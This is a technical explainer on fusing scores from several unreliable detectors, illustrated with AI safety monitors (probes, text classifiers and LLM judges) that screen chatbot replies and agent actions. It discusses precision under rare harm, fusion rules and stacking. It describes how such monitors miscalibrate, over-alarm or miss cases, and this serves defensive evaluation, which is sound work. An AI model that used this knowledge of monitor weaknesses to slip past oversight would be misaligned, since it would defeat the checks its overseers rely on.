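# Combining the scores of several unreliable detectors with a second classifier

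## Detectors, scores and the second decision

A second classifier is a rule or a trained model that uses the scores of several detectors to decide whether to raise an alarm. The detectors examine the item itself, which might be an email, a medical scan, a network log or a chatbot's reply. The second classifier receives only their scores, one number from each detector.

Suppose a chatbot writes a reply to a user's chemistry question, and three detectors each score the reply from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) before the user sees it. A text classifier trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text gives it 0.95. A probe gives it 0.80. The probe is a very small model whose input is not the text but the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while writing. A second language model, which judges the reply using written instructions, gives it 0.75. The system must then use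 these scores to decide whether to block the reply.

### From score to verdict

A score is a detector's graded output before anyone applies a threshold, and different detectors produce it in different ways. For the fine-tuned text monitor in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), the score is the probability it gives to the label "unsafe" rather than "safe" as its next word. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, train probes that reduce the activations to one number and scale it to between 0 and 1. A graded score is harder to get from judges, because they tend to answer yes or no. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a prompt released by Meta for judging whether an AI agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. They used the probability of the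 answer "true" as the score when they ran the prompt on an open model, but on a commercial model they used the number of flagged steps, which is a much coarser score.

A threshold turns a score into a verdict, the yes-or-no answer. If the text classifier's threshold is 0.94, the chemistry reply, at 0.95, gets a yes. Two rates describe how good such verdicts are. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the detector flags, say 60% for this classifier, and the false positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags, say 1%. Both rates depend on what counts as one item. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm whenever the monitor fires at any step of a safe reply, so a detector that rescores a long reply as the model writes it has many chances to raise a false alarm on the same reply.

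Both rates change with the threshold. With the threshold lowered to 0.5, the classifier might catch 90% of unsafe replies and flag 10% of safe ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe reply scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect detector has 1, and the text classifier here would have about 0.97.

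The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should shift one's opinion. It is the frequency of the evidence among unsafe items divided by its frequency among safe items. If we know only that the text classifier raised an alarm, the ratio is 60% divided by 1%, or 60. Knowing the score can change the ratio considerably. If 6.5% of unsafe replies and 0.34% of safe ones score between 0.94 and 0.96, a score of about 0.95 has a likelihood ratio of 19. A score of 0.95 is still an alarm, but it is weaker evidence than the average alarm, because the average includes all the replies at 0.99.

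Calibration is agreement between a score, read as a probability, and the observed frequency of unsafe items. On a test set where half the replies are unsafe, a likelihood ratio of 19 means that 19 out of 20 replies with this score are unsafe. That is 95%, so on this test set the classifier's 0.95 is perfectly calibrated. Now move the same classifier to live traffic with one unsafe reply in 10,000. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, the score multiplies them by 19, and the probability comes out at about 0.2%. So calibration is a property of a detector together with a particular stream of items, whereas the likelihood ratio carries over, provided that the unsafe and the safe replies each look the way they did before. Often they don't. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, cites earlier findings that monitors' scores are poorly calibrated once the data shift.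 (The word has a second use in this literature. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, "calibrate" a classifier to a 0.1% refusal rate on a public set of chatbot conversations, they are choosing a threshold, and the scores may still be nonsense as probabilities.)

### Why the false positive rate decides when harm is rare

If 100 of a million replies are unsafe, the text classifier flags 60 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 safe replies, which is 9,999. So 60 of its 10,059 alarms, or about 0.6%, are real.

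The usual name for this share is precision. If π is the share of unsafe items in the traffic, then

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

The same classifier, with the same recall and the same false positive rate, looks like this as harm gets rarer:

| Unsafe replies | Real alarms per million replies | False alarms per million replies | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
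| 1 in 2 | 300,000 | 5,000 | 98.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 6,000 | 9,900 | 37.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 600 | 9,990 | 5.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60 | 9,999 | 0.6% |

Better recall hardly helps in the last row. Even if the classifier caught all 100 unsafe replies, only 1% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real at 60% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.006%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer break-ins. He imagined a small installation that logs a million audit records a day, twenty of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all twenty would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to check them.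 He admitted that his intrusion rate was a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. If one in 1,000 is, the defence has to cut its false positive rate tenfold to stay at about that level.

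The AUROC does not show the effect of how common unsafe items are, because neither axis of the ROC curve depends on their frequency. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained to spot hijacked AI agents has a respectable AUROC of 0.879. If attackers hijack 2% of sessions, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If they hijack 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts are true. Standard tests rarely reveal this problem. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and found that none varied that share.

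A false positive rate should also be reported with a description of the safe items used to measure it. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision is 11.7% when measured against ordinary harmless sessions only, and 3.9% against "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues use this distinction to choose a threshold for Gemini's probes. They weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, but weight a false alarm on a harmless request that looks like a cyberattack less heavily than a miss.

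Adding a second classifier does not solve these problems and can make them worse. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a trained ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector, AIDE-PROGAN. When 1% of images are synthetic, the single detector's precision is 56.5% and the ensemble's is 12.8%, because the ensemble has 9.4 times the false positive rate. These figures imply that the ensemble's recall is only about 6% higher in relative terms. That gain does not justify the extra false positives on a content platform with so few synthetic images, but it might where half the images are synthetic.

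### Votes, cascades, bagging and boosting

People use the word "ensemble" for several arrangements that are easy to confuse with a second classifier.

In a vote, each detector applies its own threshold, and a fixed rule counts the verdicts. If the probe and the judge in the chemistry case have thresholds of 0.9, the text classifier votes to block the reply, the other two vote to allow it, and the majority lets it through. A stricter rule, which blocks whenever any detector raises an alarm, would stop the reply. Under either rule, the outcome would be the same if the probe had scored the reply 0.02 instead of 0.80, but a second classifier receives the score itself and can use that difference.

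A cascade exists mainly to save money. Running a large language model over every request is expensive, while a probe costs next to nothing because the chatbot has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues therefore set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to the language model. Their best cascades sent fewer than 10% of requests to the language model and had a lower measured error than that model alone, though the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. A cascade differs from a second classifier because a single detector decides each request. Once the language model has classified a request, the probe's score no longer affects the result.

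Real systems mix the two. Anthropic's safeguard for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, begins as a cascade: a probe screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, however, the system keeps the probe's score and computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

with both scores expressed as logits, the logarithms of the odds (a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 and a logit of 2.9). This is about as small as a second classifier gets, with two weights and a threshold. It can overrule either detector on an escalated exchange, but it can't rescue a harmful exchange that the probe never escalated. During a month of trial on live traffic the flag rate was 0.05%, which is very low. Even so, if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught every one of them, four flags in five would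 be mistakes. *SafeLLM* (2025) drops the cascade and always adds two numbers: an external classifier's probability that a text is toxic, and the probability that a language model, asked to judge the text, answers "harmful".

Bagging and boosting belong to an earlier stage because they are methods for building the detectors themselves. Bagging trains many models of one kind, each on a random resample of the same training data, and then averages their outputs or lets them vote. Boosting trains models one after another and gives extra weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. Both methods require control over how the models are trained. Someone combining a probe, a vendor's text classifier and a prompted judge usually lacks that control, because the detectors are already built and only their scores are available. A system can still combine a model built this way with another detector.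 For example, Agent-Sentry, one of the detectors in the audit by Abbasi and colleagues, can use XGBoost, a boosted collection of decision trees, in front of a language-model judge.

Stacking, short for stacked generalisation, means training the second classifier on the detectors' scores for labelled examples. Safety researchers also say "stacking monitors" when they run several at once, as Karne does, without training a model to combine their scores.

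### More evidence, or the same evidence again

If each detector is well calibrated on a test set that is half unsafe, the chemistry reply's scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75 correspond to likelihood ratios of 19, 4 and 3. If the detectors also err independently, meaning that one detector's score doesn't help predict another's among unsafe replies, and likewise among safe ones, the ratios can be multiplied. Their product is 228, which raises the probability that the reply is unsafe from 1 in 10,000 to about 2.2%. This combined evidence is stronger than an average alarm from the text classifier, even though two of the three detectors stayed below their thresholds.

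But all three detectors may have reacted to the same thing, such as the name of a toxic reagent that also appears in plenty of homework. The probe and the judge then add no information, so the ratio stays at 19 and the probability at 0.2%, less than a tenth of the other answer. The three scores are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires a record of how the detectors behaved together on items with known labels.

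Published results are mixed on whether averaging detectors' scores improves detection. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging a probe with a text classifier beat either one alone, and that the probe's scores tracked the classifier's less closely than another text classifier's did. They chose the averaging weight on the test data, which somewhat inflates the result. Karne tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors at a fixed false positive rate of 1%, and averaging the two scores beat the best single monitor for only one pair. These results leave open when another detector's score improves the decision and when it only repeats the others' mistakes.

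## What graded scores add to yes-or-no verdicts

Suppose two detectors score every reply, and each detector's scores on safe replies follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On unsafe replies, the mean is 1.5 and the distribution is otherwise the same. A detector's separation, or d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, so both detectors have d′ = 1.5. Suppose also that the detectors err independently and that the system as a whole may flag 1% of safe replies.

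To flag only 1% of safe replies, a single detector needs a threshold of 2.33. That is 0.83 standard deviations above the mean unsafe score, so the detector catches 20.4% of unsafe replies. Adding a second detector raises recall to 26%, 34% or 42%, depending only on the rule that combines the two.

### The best possible rule

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, identifies the best rule. Think of the 1% as a budget. Every possible pair of scores has some frequency among safe replies, which is what it costs to flag that pair, and some frequency among unsafe replies, which is what flagging it gains. If a rule flags pairs that are 5 times as common among unsafe replies and passes pairs that are 20 times as common, it can swap some of the first for some of the second at equal cost and catch more. No such swap is left once the rule flags the pairs with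 the highest ratios and stops when the budget runs out. So the best rule is to flag when

p(s₁, …, sₙ | unsafe) / p(s₁, …, sₙ | safe) > c,

where s₁ to sₙ are the detectors' scores and the cut-off c sets the false positive rate. The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio of all the scores taken together.

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) points out that any transformation that preserves the order of the ratios, such as taking logarithms, gives an equally good rule. The ratio doesn't include the frequency of unsafe items, though that frequency should influence the choice of c. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) uses the lemma to justify its detectors of malicious requests, whose scores approximate the logarithm of this ratio.

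However, nobody knows the joint frequencies. If we divide each score into ten bands, two detectors produce 100 combinations, but seven produce ten million, most of which will never appear in a labelled test set. Some biometric systems estimate the frequencies anyway, using smooth curves instead of bands. *An Integrated Soft Computing Approach to a Multi-biometric Security Model* (2018) notes that the result is no longer optimal when the estimated curves are wrong.

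Independence removes most of this difficulty, because the separate ratios can then be multiplied, as in the chemistry case, and their logarithms add:

log L = log L₁ + log L₂ + … + log Lₙ.

Now each detector needs only its own curve. For the two bell curves above, the log ratio of a single score s is 1.5s − 1.125, a straight line with the same slope for both detectors. Adding the log ratios therefore ranks replies in the same order as adding the raw scores.

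### Three rules at the same false positive rate

Suppose a reply is flagged when either detector fires. If this rule may flag 1% of safe replies, each detector may flag a share p of them, where 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.01, so p is 0.5%. This requires a threshold of 2.57, at which each detector catches 14.1% of unsafe replies. Together they catch 1 − (1 − 0.141)² = 26%.

If a reply is flagged only when both detectors fire, then p² = 0.01, so each detector may flag 10% of safe replies. The threshold drops to 1.28, slightly below the mean unsafe score, and each detector catches 58.6% of unsafe replies. Both fire on 0.586² ≈ 34% of unsafe replies.

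**Adding the scores** gives a sum with a mean of 0 on safe replies and 3 on unsafe ones, and a standard deviation of √2 on each. The separation is therefore 3/√2 = 2.12. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the safe mean, at a sum of 3.29. This is 0.2 standard deviations above the unsafe mean, so recall is 42%.

Three individual replies show where the difference comes from:

| Scores | Joint likelihood ratio | Either (2.57) | Both (1.28) | Sum (3.29) |
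|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 and −1.0 | 1.2 | flag | pass | pass |
| 1.3 and 1.3 | 5.2 | pass | flag | pass |
| 2.4 and 1.2 | 23 | pass | pass | flag |

The either rule uses part of its budget to flag the first reply, even though the reply's low second score cancels its high first score and leaves almost no evidence. Both threshold rules fail to flag the third reply, which is by far the most suspicious, because each of its scores is just below the threshold.

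A comparison like this only works at equal false positive rates, and published ones often aren't made that way. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a set of rules that blocks dangerous actions by AI agents, with a language model to judge whatever the rules let through. On the paper's own benchmark, adding the language model cut missed attacks from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised false positives from 2.3% to 9.0%. The extra alarms therefore covered 4.6% of the unsafe actions and 6.7% of the safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. On a second, independent benchmark the ratio was 2.3. These figures don't show whether adding the language model caught more attacks than broadening the rules to block more actions would have at the same false positive rate.

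The both rule's advantage over the either rule also depends on each detector being usable at a lenient threshold, and a pattern-matching rule has no threshold to relax. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compares several ways of combining such rules with a language model, using the same stored outputs for each. The pattern rules missed every medium and hard attack, so requiring agreement discarded most of the language model's detections. With Gemma 4 as the language model, the either rule added 27 false positives to the 57 that the model produced alone.

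### When only the verdicts are available

Sometimes a vendor supplies a yes or a no and nothing else. Chair and Varshney worked out in 1986 how best to combine such verdicts, and Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, adapted the answer to a fixed false positive rate. The principle is the same as before, since a verdict is just a score with two values. If the detectors err independently, an alarm adds

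log(recall / false positive rate)

to the total, and silence subtracts

log((1 − false positive rate) / (1 − recall)).

Suppose detector A has 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate, while detectors B and C each have 60% recall and a 20% false positive rate. If only A flags a reply, the likelihood ratio is 60 × ½ × ½ = 15. If only B and C flag it, the ratio is 3 × 3 × 0.4 = 3.6. A majority vote passes the first reply and flags the second, although the evidence for flagging the first is stronger. Counting votes is only optimal when the detectors are equally good, and even then the best threshold may not be a majority. Weighting the votes requires measurements of each detector's recall and false positive rate. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* observes that these are not always available in practice.

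Even perfect weights can't recover the information lost when thresholds turn scores into verdicts. Thomopoulos and colleagues prove that two equally good detectors with fixed thresholds gain nothing from pooling their verdicts. In the worked example, with each threshold fixed at 2.33, the both rule flags 0.01% of safe replies and the either rule flags 1.99%. Hitting 1% therefore means flagging every reply that sets off both detectors and a random half of those that set off only one. That catches 20.4% of unsafe replies, the same as one detector alone. The both rule reached 34% only because we could move the thresholds.

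With three or more detectors, pooling verdicts does help, but the loss remains. Thomopoulos and colleagues give an example with four strong detectors, each with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate:

| What each detector passes on | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1.4% | 99.95% |
| Verdict, plus whether the score was close to the threshold | 0.13% | 99.98% |
| Full score | 0.1% | 99.98% |

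One extra bit per detector, which gives four levels instead of two, recovers nearly all the benefit of fine-grained scores. This is encouraging for anyone who works with prompted judges, which rarely produce such scores. Four levels may be enough, at least if each level represents what it is supposed to.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses three language models to judge whether chatbot replies put children at risk, and compares yes-or-no judgements with grades from 1 to 5. The final score is 0.7 times Claude Opus 4.6's grade, plus 0.25 times GPT-5.4's, plus 0.05 times Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and a score of 1.7 or more counts as unacceptable. If the other two models both give a 1, the reply is acceptable when GPT-5.4 gives a 3 and unacceptable when it gives a 4. A yes-or-no vote can't make that distinction. Agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is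 perfect, was 0.45 to 0.46 for the votes and 0.55 for the weighted grades. The comparison isn't strictly like for like, because Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tuned the weights and the cut-off to match human labels.

### Fixed rules and what they assume

A fixed rule combines scores without learning from labelled examples of them. Only the threshold needs fitting, which is why people try such rules first. But each rule assumes something about the detectors. Here are the common rules, with their recall in the worked example. Where a rule needs probabilities, they are perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half unsafe.

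| Rule | What it compares with the cut-off | Recall | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, or maximum | The highest score | 26% | Each unsafe item is visible to only one detector |
| Both, or minimum | The lowest score | 34% | Every detector reacts to every unsafe item, at least weakly |
| Mean rank | The average position among safe items' scores | about 38% | The detectors are equally good but their scales differ |
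| Mean | The average probability | about 39% | The probabilities are roughly right but can't be trusted near 0 and 1 |
| Product | The product of the odds | 42% | The probabilities are accurate and the errors independent |

The either rule does badly in this example but can do well in others. Suppose half of all unsafe replies raise only the first detector's score and the other half raise only the second's. The joint likelihood ratio is then the average of the two separate ratios, so one very high ratio dominates it. A low score from one detector does little to offset a high score from the other, and flagging on the maximum is close to the best rule.

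Mean rank replaces each score with the share of safe items that score lower. This makes any two scales comparable, but it shrinks the differences among the highest scores, where decisions are made. In the worked example, moving from the 99th percentile of safe scores to the 99.9th triples the likelihood ratio but changes the rank by less than 0.01.

Combining ranks also ignores differences in detector quality, as does averaging raw scores. If the second detector has d′ = 0.5 instead of 1.5, adding its score at equal weight gives a recall of 18%, compared with 20% from the better detector alone. Weighting the scores 3 to 1 in favor of the better detector would raise recall to 23%, and stacking can learn such weights from data. Something similar may explain why Karne's seven monitors together missed more harmful requests than the best one alone.

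Calibrated probabilities avoid this problem, because a weak but well-calibrated detector rarely gives a probability far from 0.5 and so has little effect on the combined score. That would explain why Alkoot and Kittler found, in *Investigating The Fusion of Classifiers Designed Under Different Bayes Errors*, that adding a weaker classifier made voting worse but did not affect the sum of the classifiers' probabilities.

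### Why the mean tolerates bad estimates

In theory, the product of the detectors' probabilities is a better score than their mean. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, derive the product from the assumption of independence alone. To derive the sum, which is the mean up to a constant, they also have to assume that no classifier's probability ever moves far from the starting probability. They write each probability as the starting value times 1 + δ, multiply out, and drop every term that contains two or more δs. The added assumption is false for a useful detector, which is meant to produce probabilities far from the starting value.

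The sum still performed best. The first experiment tested verifying the identity of 37 people from a frontal view of the face, a profile and a voice recording. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was 1.4% for voice alone, 1.4% for the product and 0.7% for the sum. In the second experiment, four classifiers were used to read handwritten digits. The best of them was right 94.8% of the time, the sum 98.1%, and the product 84.7%, which was worse than any of the four.

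Their explanation is that the product magnifies errors in the estimates. If classifier i reports a probability Pᵢ + eᵢ where Pᵢ would be correct, the two results are off by factors of roughly

product: 1 + Σ(eᵢ / Pᵢ)

sum: 1 + Σeᵢ / ΣPᵢ.

Multiplying probabilities magnifies errors in small ones, because each error is divided by the probability it affects. If three detectors should report 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, but the third reports 0.001, multiplying the odds gives a 27% probability that the item is unsafe instead of 95%. The mean falls only from 0.65 to 0.63. An exact zero has an even larger effect, because it makes the product zero whatever the other detectors report. In the digit data, there were many cases in which one classifier gave the correct digit a probability of 0.00 while another gave it 1.00.

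Not every experiment favours the sum. Van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998), in *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers*, found that the product was the best way to combine linear classifiers, while the median was best for classifiers that look up the most similar training examples. These lookup classifiers often estimate probabilities by counting, and a count can easily be zero, so the results fit Kittler's explanation better than they might seem to.

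Having only two classes also narrows the gap between the rules. *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* (Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel, 2001) proves that the arithmetic and geometric means are equivalent for two classifiers and two classes, because p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) exactly when p₁ + p₂ > 1. But this assumes that the more likely class wins. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate has a much stricter cut-off, and there the rules disagree again. Scores of 0.99 and 0.60 have a lower mean than 0.85 and 0.85 but higher combined odds, 149 to 1 compared with 32 to 1. In the worked example, where the probabilities are exactly right, using the mean lowers recall by about three points. That loss seems to me acceptable in return for protection against one absurd score.

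### Counting the same evidence twice

Every rule that multiplies likelihood ratios assumes the detectors are independent, and the simplest way to break that assumption is to include the same detector twice. Suppose that 1% of replies are unsafe and a detector's score has a likelihood ratio of 9. The odds that the reply is unsafe go from 1:99 to 9:99, and the probability from 1% to 8%. If the same detector is installed a second time, its score is identical and adds no information, but the rule still multiplies by 9 again. The odds become 81:99, and the probability 45%. A third copy would bring the probability to 88%.

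If the copies are the only detectors, doubling every log ratio makes the probabilities wrong but leaves the replies in the same order, so a threshold chosen on real data still catches the same replies. If there is also a different detector, the duplication harms the ranking too. In the worked example, copying the first detector gives it twice the weight of the second, and recall drops from 42% to 38%. Real detectors are rarely exact copies, and partly correlated detectors fall somewhere between independent ones and exact copies.

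*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* gives a version of the optimal rule for verdicts that allows for correlation between detectors. It requires the correlations among every pair of detectors, every triple, and so on, up to all the detectors together. For seven detectors, the rule needs 120 coefficients for unsafe items and another 120 for safe ones.

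### Scores on different scales, or stuck near 1

Graded scores beat verdicts in the worked example, but the example favored graded scores because both detectors used the same scale. If the second detector grades from 0 to 10 while the first still grades from 0 to 1, the sum consists almost entirely of the second score, and recall falls from 42% to 25% even though neither detector has become worse. The "either" and "both" rules, with a separate threshold for each detector, still catch 26% and 34%, so both beat the sum when the scales don't match. Mean rank still catches about 38%, which makes it a sensible default when nothing is known about the scales.

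Recalibrating scores can work better than ranking them if labelled data are available. *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019) combines systems that recognise people from the area around the eye, each with its own range of scores. It converts every score to a log likelihood ratio before adding them, so a given number represents the same amount of evidence whichever system produced it.

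Detectors' scores often aren't on the same scale, even when they all run from 0 to 1. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested classifiers that screen text for language models and found that two of the most accurate, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable confidence scores. Qwen3Guard made far more of its mistakes at over 90% confidence than the paper's own model did.

An overconfident classifier can badly distort the result of a rule that multiplies odds. Suppose one classifier gives a reply a 0.999 probability of being unsafe and two other detectors give it 0.1. The combined odds are 999 × 1/9 × 1/9, or about 12 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. But if, in labelled data, the classifier gives scores this high to 30% of unsafe replies and 3% of safe ones, the true likelihood ratio is 10, not 999, and the combined probability is 11%.

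Converting scores to ranks or recalibrating them cannot separate scores that are exactly equal. If the classifier's output rounds to 1.00 on 3% of safe replies, no threshold on that classifier alone will give a 1% false positive rate and still catch any unsafe replies. The remedy is to use the score before rounding, preferably as a logit, or to break ties with another detector's score.

Recalibrating detectors one at a time also does nothing about copies, which can each be perfectly calibrated and still count the same evidence twice.

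## Stacked generalisation: training the second classifier

Stacking can handle duplicate detectors because it fits the weights of all the detectors together on labelled replies. If the same detector is installed twice, the fitted weights on the two log ratios add up to 1 instead of 2, so its evidence counts only once. Fitting the weights also corrects for mismatched scales, since a detector that grades from 0 to 10 gets a tenth of the weight it would get on a scale from 0 to 1.

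### Wolpert's idea

*Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) treats combining models as a prediction problem in which the inputs are the models' outputs and the target is the true answer. Any learning method can be tried on it. Two methods already in use, both of which Wolpert called "extraordinarily dumb", are crude solutions to this problem. Choosing the model with the best test results amounts to using a second classifier that can use only one of its inputs, and averaging amounts to using one that ignores the labelled data.

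He tested the idea on reading English aloud, where the task is to predict the sound of a letter from the text around it. One model used only the letter itself and was right 69% of the time. Another used only the letter before it (23%), and a third used only the letter after it (25%). A second classifier trained on their three guesses was right 88% of the time on 2,189 new cases.

This is close to a best case for stacking, because each model had information that the other two lacked. The letter c sounds different in "cat" and "cell", and a model whose only input is the c can't distinguish them, but the guess based on the next letter differs. Wolpert was clear that a weak model helps only if it adds something the others don't supply, and is otherwise a "red herring".

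### Why the scores must be held out

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled replies and wants to use them to train both the detectors and the second classifier. Stacking then goes like this:

1. Divide the replies at random into five folds of 200.
2. Set one fold aside and train every detector on the other 800 replies.
3. Score the 200 replies in the fold with these detectors.
4. Repeat for the other four folds. Every reply now has a score from each detector, and none of those scores comes from a detector that had the reply in its training data.
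5. Fit the second classifier to the 1,000 rows of held-out scores and labels.
6. Retrain each detector on all 1,000 replies and throw away the five earlier versions.

A new reply goes to the retrained detectors, and their scores go to the second classifier.

The invented scores below show the problem with training the detectors once and then scoring the same 1,000 replies, although this would take much less computation. Detector A is a large model that has memorised its training replies. Detector B is a simpler model that does about equally well on its training replies and new ones.

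| Reply | Truth | A, on its training data | A, held out | B, on its training data | B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | unsafe | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 3 | unsafe | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 4 | safe | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 5 | safe | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 6 | safe | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

If we fit the weights to the training-data scores by least squares, A gets 1.02 and B gets 0.01. The second classifier is then just A under another name, and on new replies it makes A's mistakes: with a cut-off of 0.5, it misses reply 2 and flags reply 4. Fitted to the held-out scores, the weights are 1.3 for A and 2.1 for B. That combination gets all six replies right, including reply 3, which B misses on its own. (Six out of six is flattering, since the same six replies set the weights.)

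This bias can put all the weight on one model. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (Chen, Klusowski and Tan, 2023) considers regression models nested inside one another, so that the largest can express everything the smaller ones can. The largest model can therefore also express any weighted combination of them, but its own fit to the training data is closer than any such combination. Weights fitted to the training data therefore go entirely to the largest model, however badly it overfits.

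Using folds means training each detector several times. Three detectors and ten folds require 33 training runs for the detectors and one for the second classifier. Folds also create a small mismatch between the held-out scores and those of the final detectors. The final detectors train on all 1,000 replies, while the versions that produce the held-out scores train on 900, so the final versions are usually a little better. More folds narrow the gap. Wolpert left out one item at a time, which nearly closes it but requires as many training runs per detector as there are items.

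### When the detectors are finished products

Someone who combines a vendor's text classifier with a prompted judge can't retrain either detector, but doesn't need to. Each detector scores the labelled replies once, and the second classifier learns from those scores. The labelled replies must still be outside every detector's training data, a condition that the folds were there to guarantee.

This is hard to check because vendors often don't say exactly what they trained on, and public safety benchmarks are an obvious source of training data. If one vendor trained on a benchmark and another didn't, the first vendor's classifier will have scores on it that look like A's in the third column of the table. The safest choice is recent traffic from the system itself, labelled after the detectors' release. A judge can cause a milder form of the same problem if its author kept adjusting the prompt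 until it did well on the labelled replies. In a mixed system, such as a vendor's classifier and a probe trained in-house, only the probe needs folds.

Folds are still useful for testing the second classifier and choosing its settings. Replies from the same conversation resemble one another and should go into the same fold, or the test will be too easy. The tutorial *Super Learner* (2026) recommends splitting by cluster in such cases and giving every fold its share of the rarer class.

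The number of labelled replies says little about how much there is to learn from them if nearly all are safe. *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner* (2022) suggests an effective sample size of

n_eff = min(n, 5 × n_rare),

where n is the number of labelled items and n_rare is the number in the rarer class. A set of 50,000 replies that includes 60 unsafe ones counts as 300. In its simulations, *Practical considerations for variable screening in the super learner* (2023) used twenty folds up to a sample size of 500 and ten above that. With 60 unsafe replies, each of twenty folds would hold three.

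Labelling more random traffic adds unsafe replies slowly when harm is rare. A team can instead add known unsafe replies from elsewhere, if they resemble the ones in the traffic. With logistic regression, the usual second classifier, a larger share of unsafe replies in the training set changes the constant term but, on average, not the weights. The team then has to set the threshold on realistic traffic.

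### Scores or verdicts as inputs

Wolpert admitted that choosing the second classifier and its inputs was still "black art". Ting and Witten (2011) tested both choices in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, first published in 1999. They combined three quite different classifiers: a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier (which treats every feature as independent evidence) and a method that looks up the most similar training examples. They used ten datasets of between 200 and 20,000 examples, and gave the second classifier either the three predicted classes or the three sets of class probabilities.

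With linear regression as the second classifier, stacking on probabilities gave a lower error than stacking on predicted classes on seven of the ten datasets and a higher error on one. Stacking on probabilities beat the best single classifier on nine datasets and tied on the tenth. Stacking on predicted classes beat it on five and lost on two. On the largest dataset, the error rate was 25.0% for the best single classifier, 23.2% for stacking on predicted classes, and 20.7% for stacking on probabilities. The gain over the best single classifier was statistically significant only on the four largest datasets.

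For a yes-or-no decision, logistic regression on logits is a natural choice:

log odds of unsafe = b + w₁ × logit(s₁) + … + wₙ × logit(sₙ).

If the detectors are calibrated and err independently, every weight should be 1, and the formula multiplies the likelihood ratios. Weights below 1 correct for duplication or overconfidence. For example, the overconfident classifier's score of 0.999 had a likelihood ratio of only 10. The logit of 0.999 is 6.9 and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so the right weight at that score is about a third.

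### Whether to allow negative weights

In 1996, Leo Breiman made Wolpert's proposal practical for regression by using a weighted sum of predictions, with the weights chosen on held-out predictions. Unrestricted weights often overfitted. The predictions were highly correlated because they were all estimates of the same target, so a large positive weight on one could offset a large negative weight on another. As Chen and colleagues recount, Breiman first limited the sum of the squared weights, then instead required every weight to be zero or more, because that seemed to work best. If such weights also add up to 1, the result always lies between the lowest and highest predictions. Breiman didn't require his weights to add up to 1, but their sum was about 1 anyway.

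Restricting the weights to be non-negative seems to matter less for classification. Ting and Witten ran their linear second classifier with and without the restriction, and the error rates never differed by more than 0.6 percentage points. They still preferred non-negative weights because these are easier to interpret. If a detector has a weight of −0.4, a higher score from it lowers the combined score, which is hard to explain to whoever reviews the alarms. A negative weight can be correct when detectors share noise, but it can also arise by chance in a small sample.

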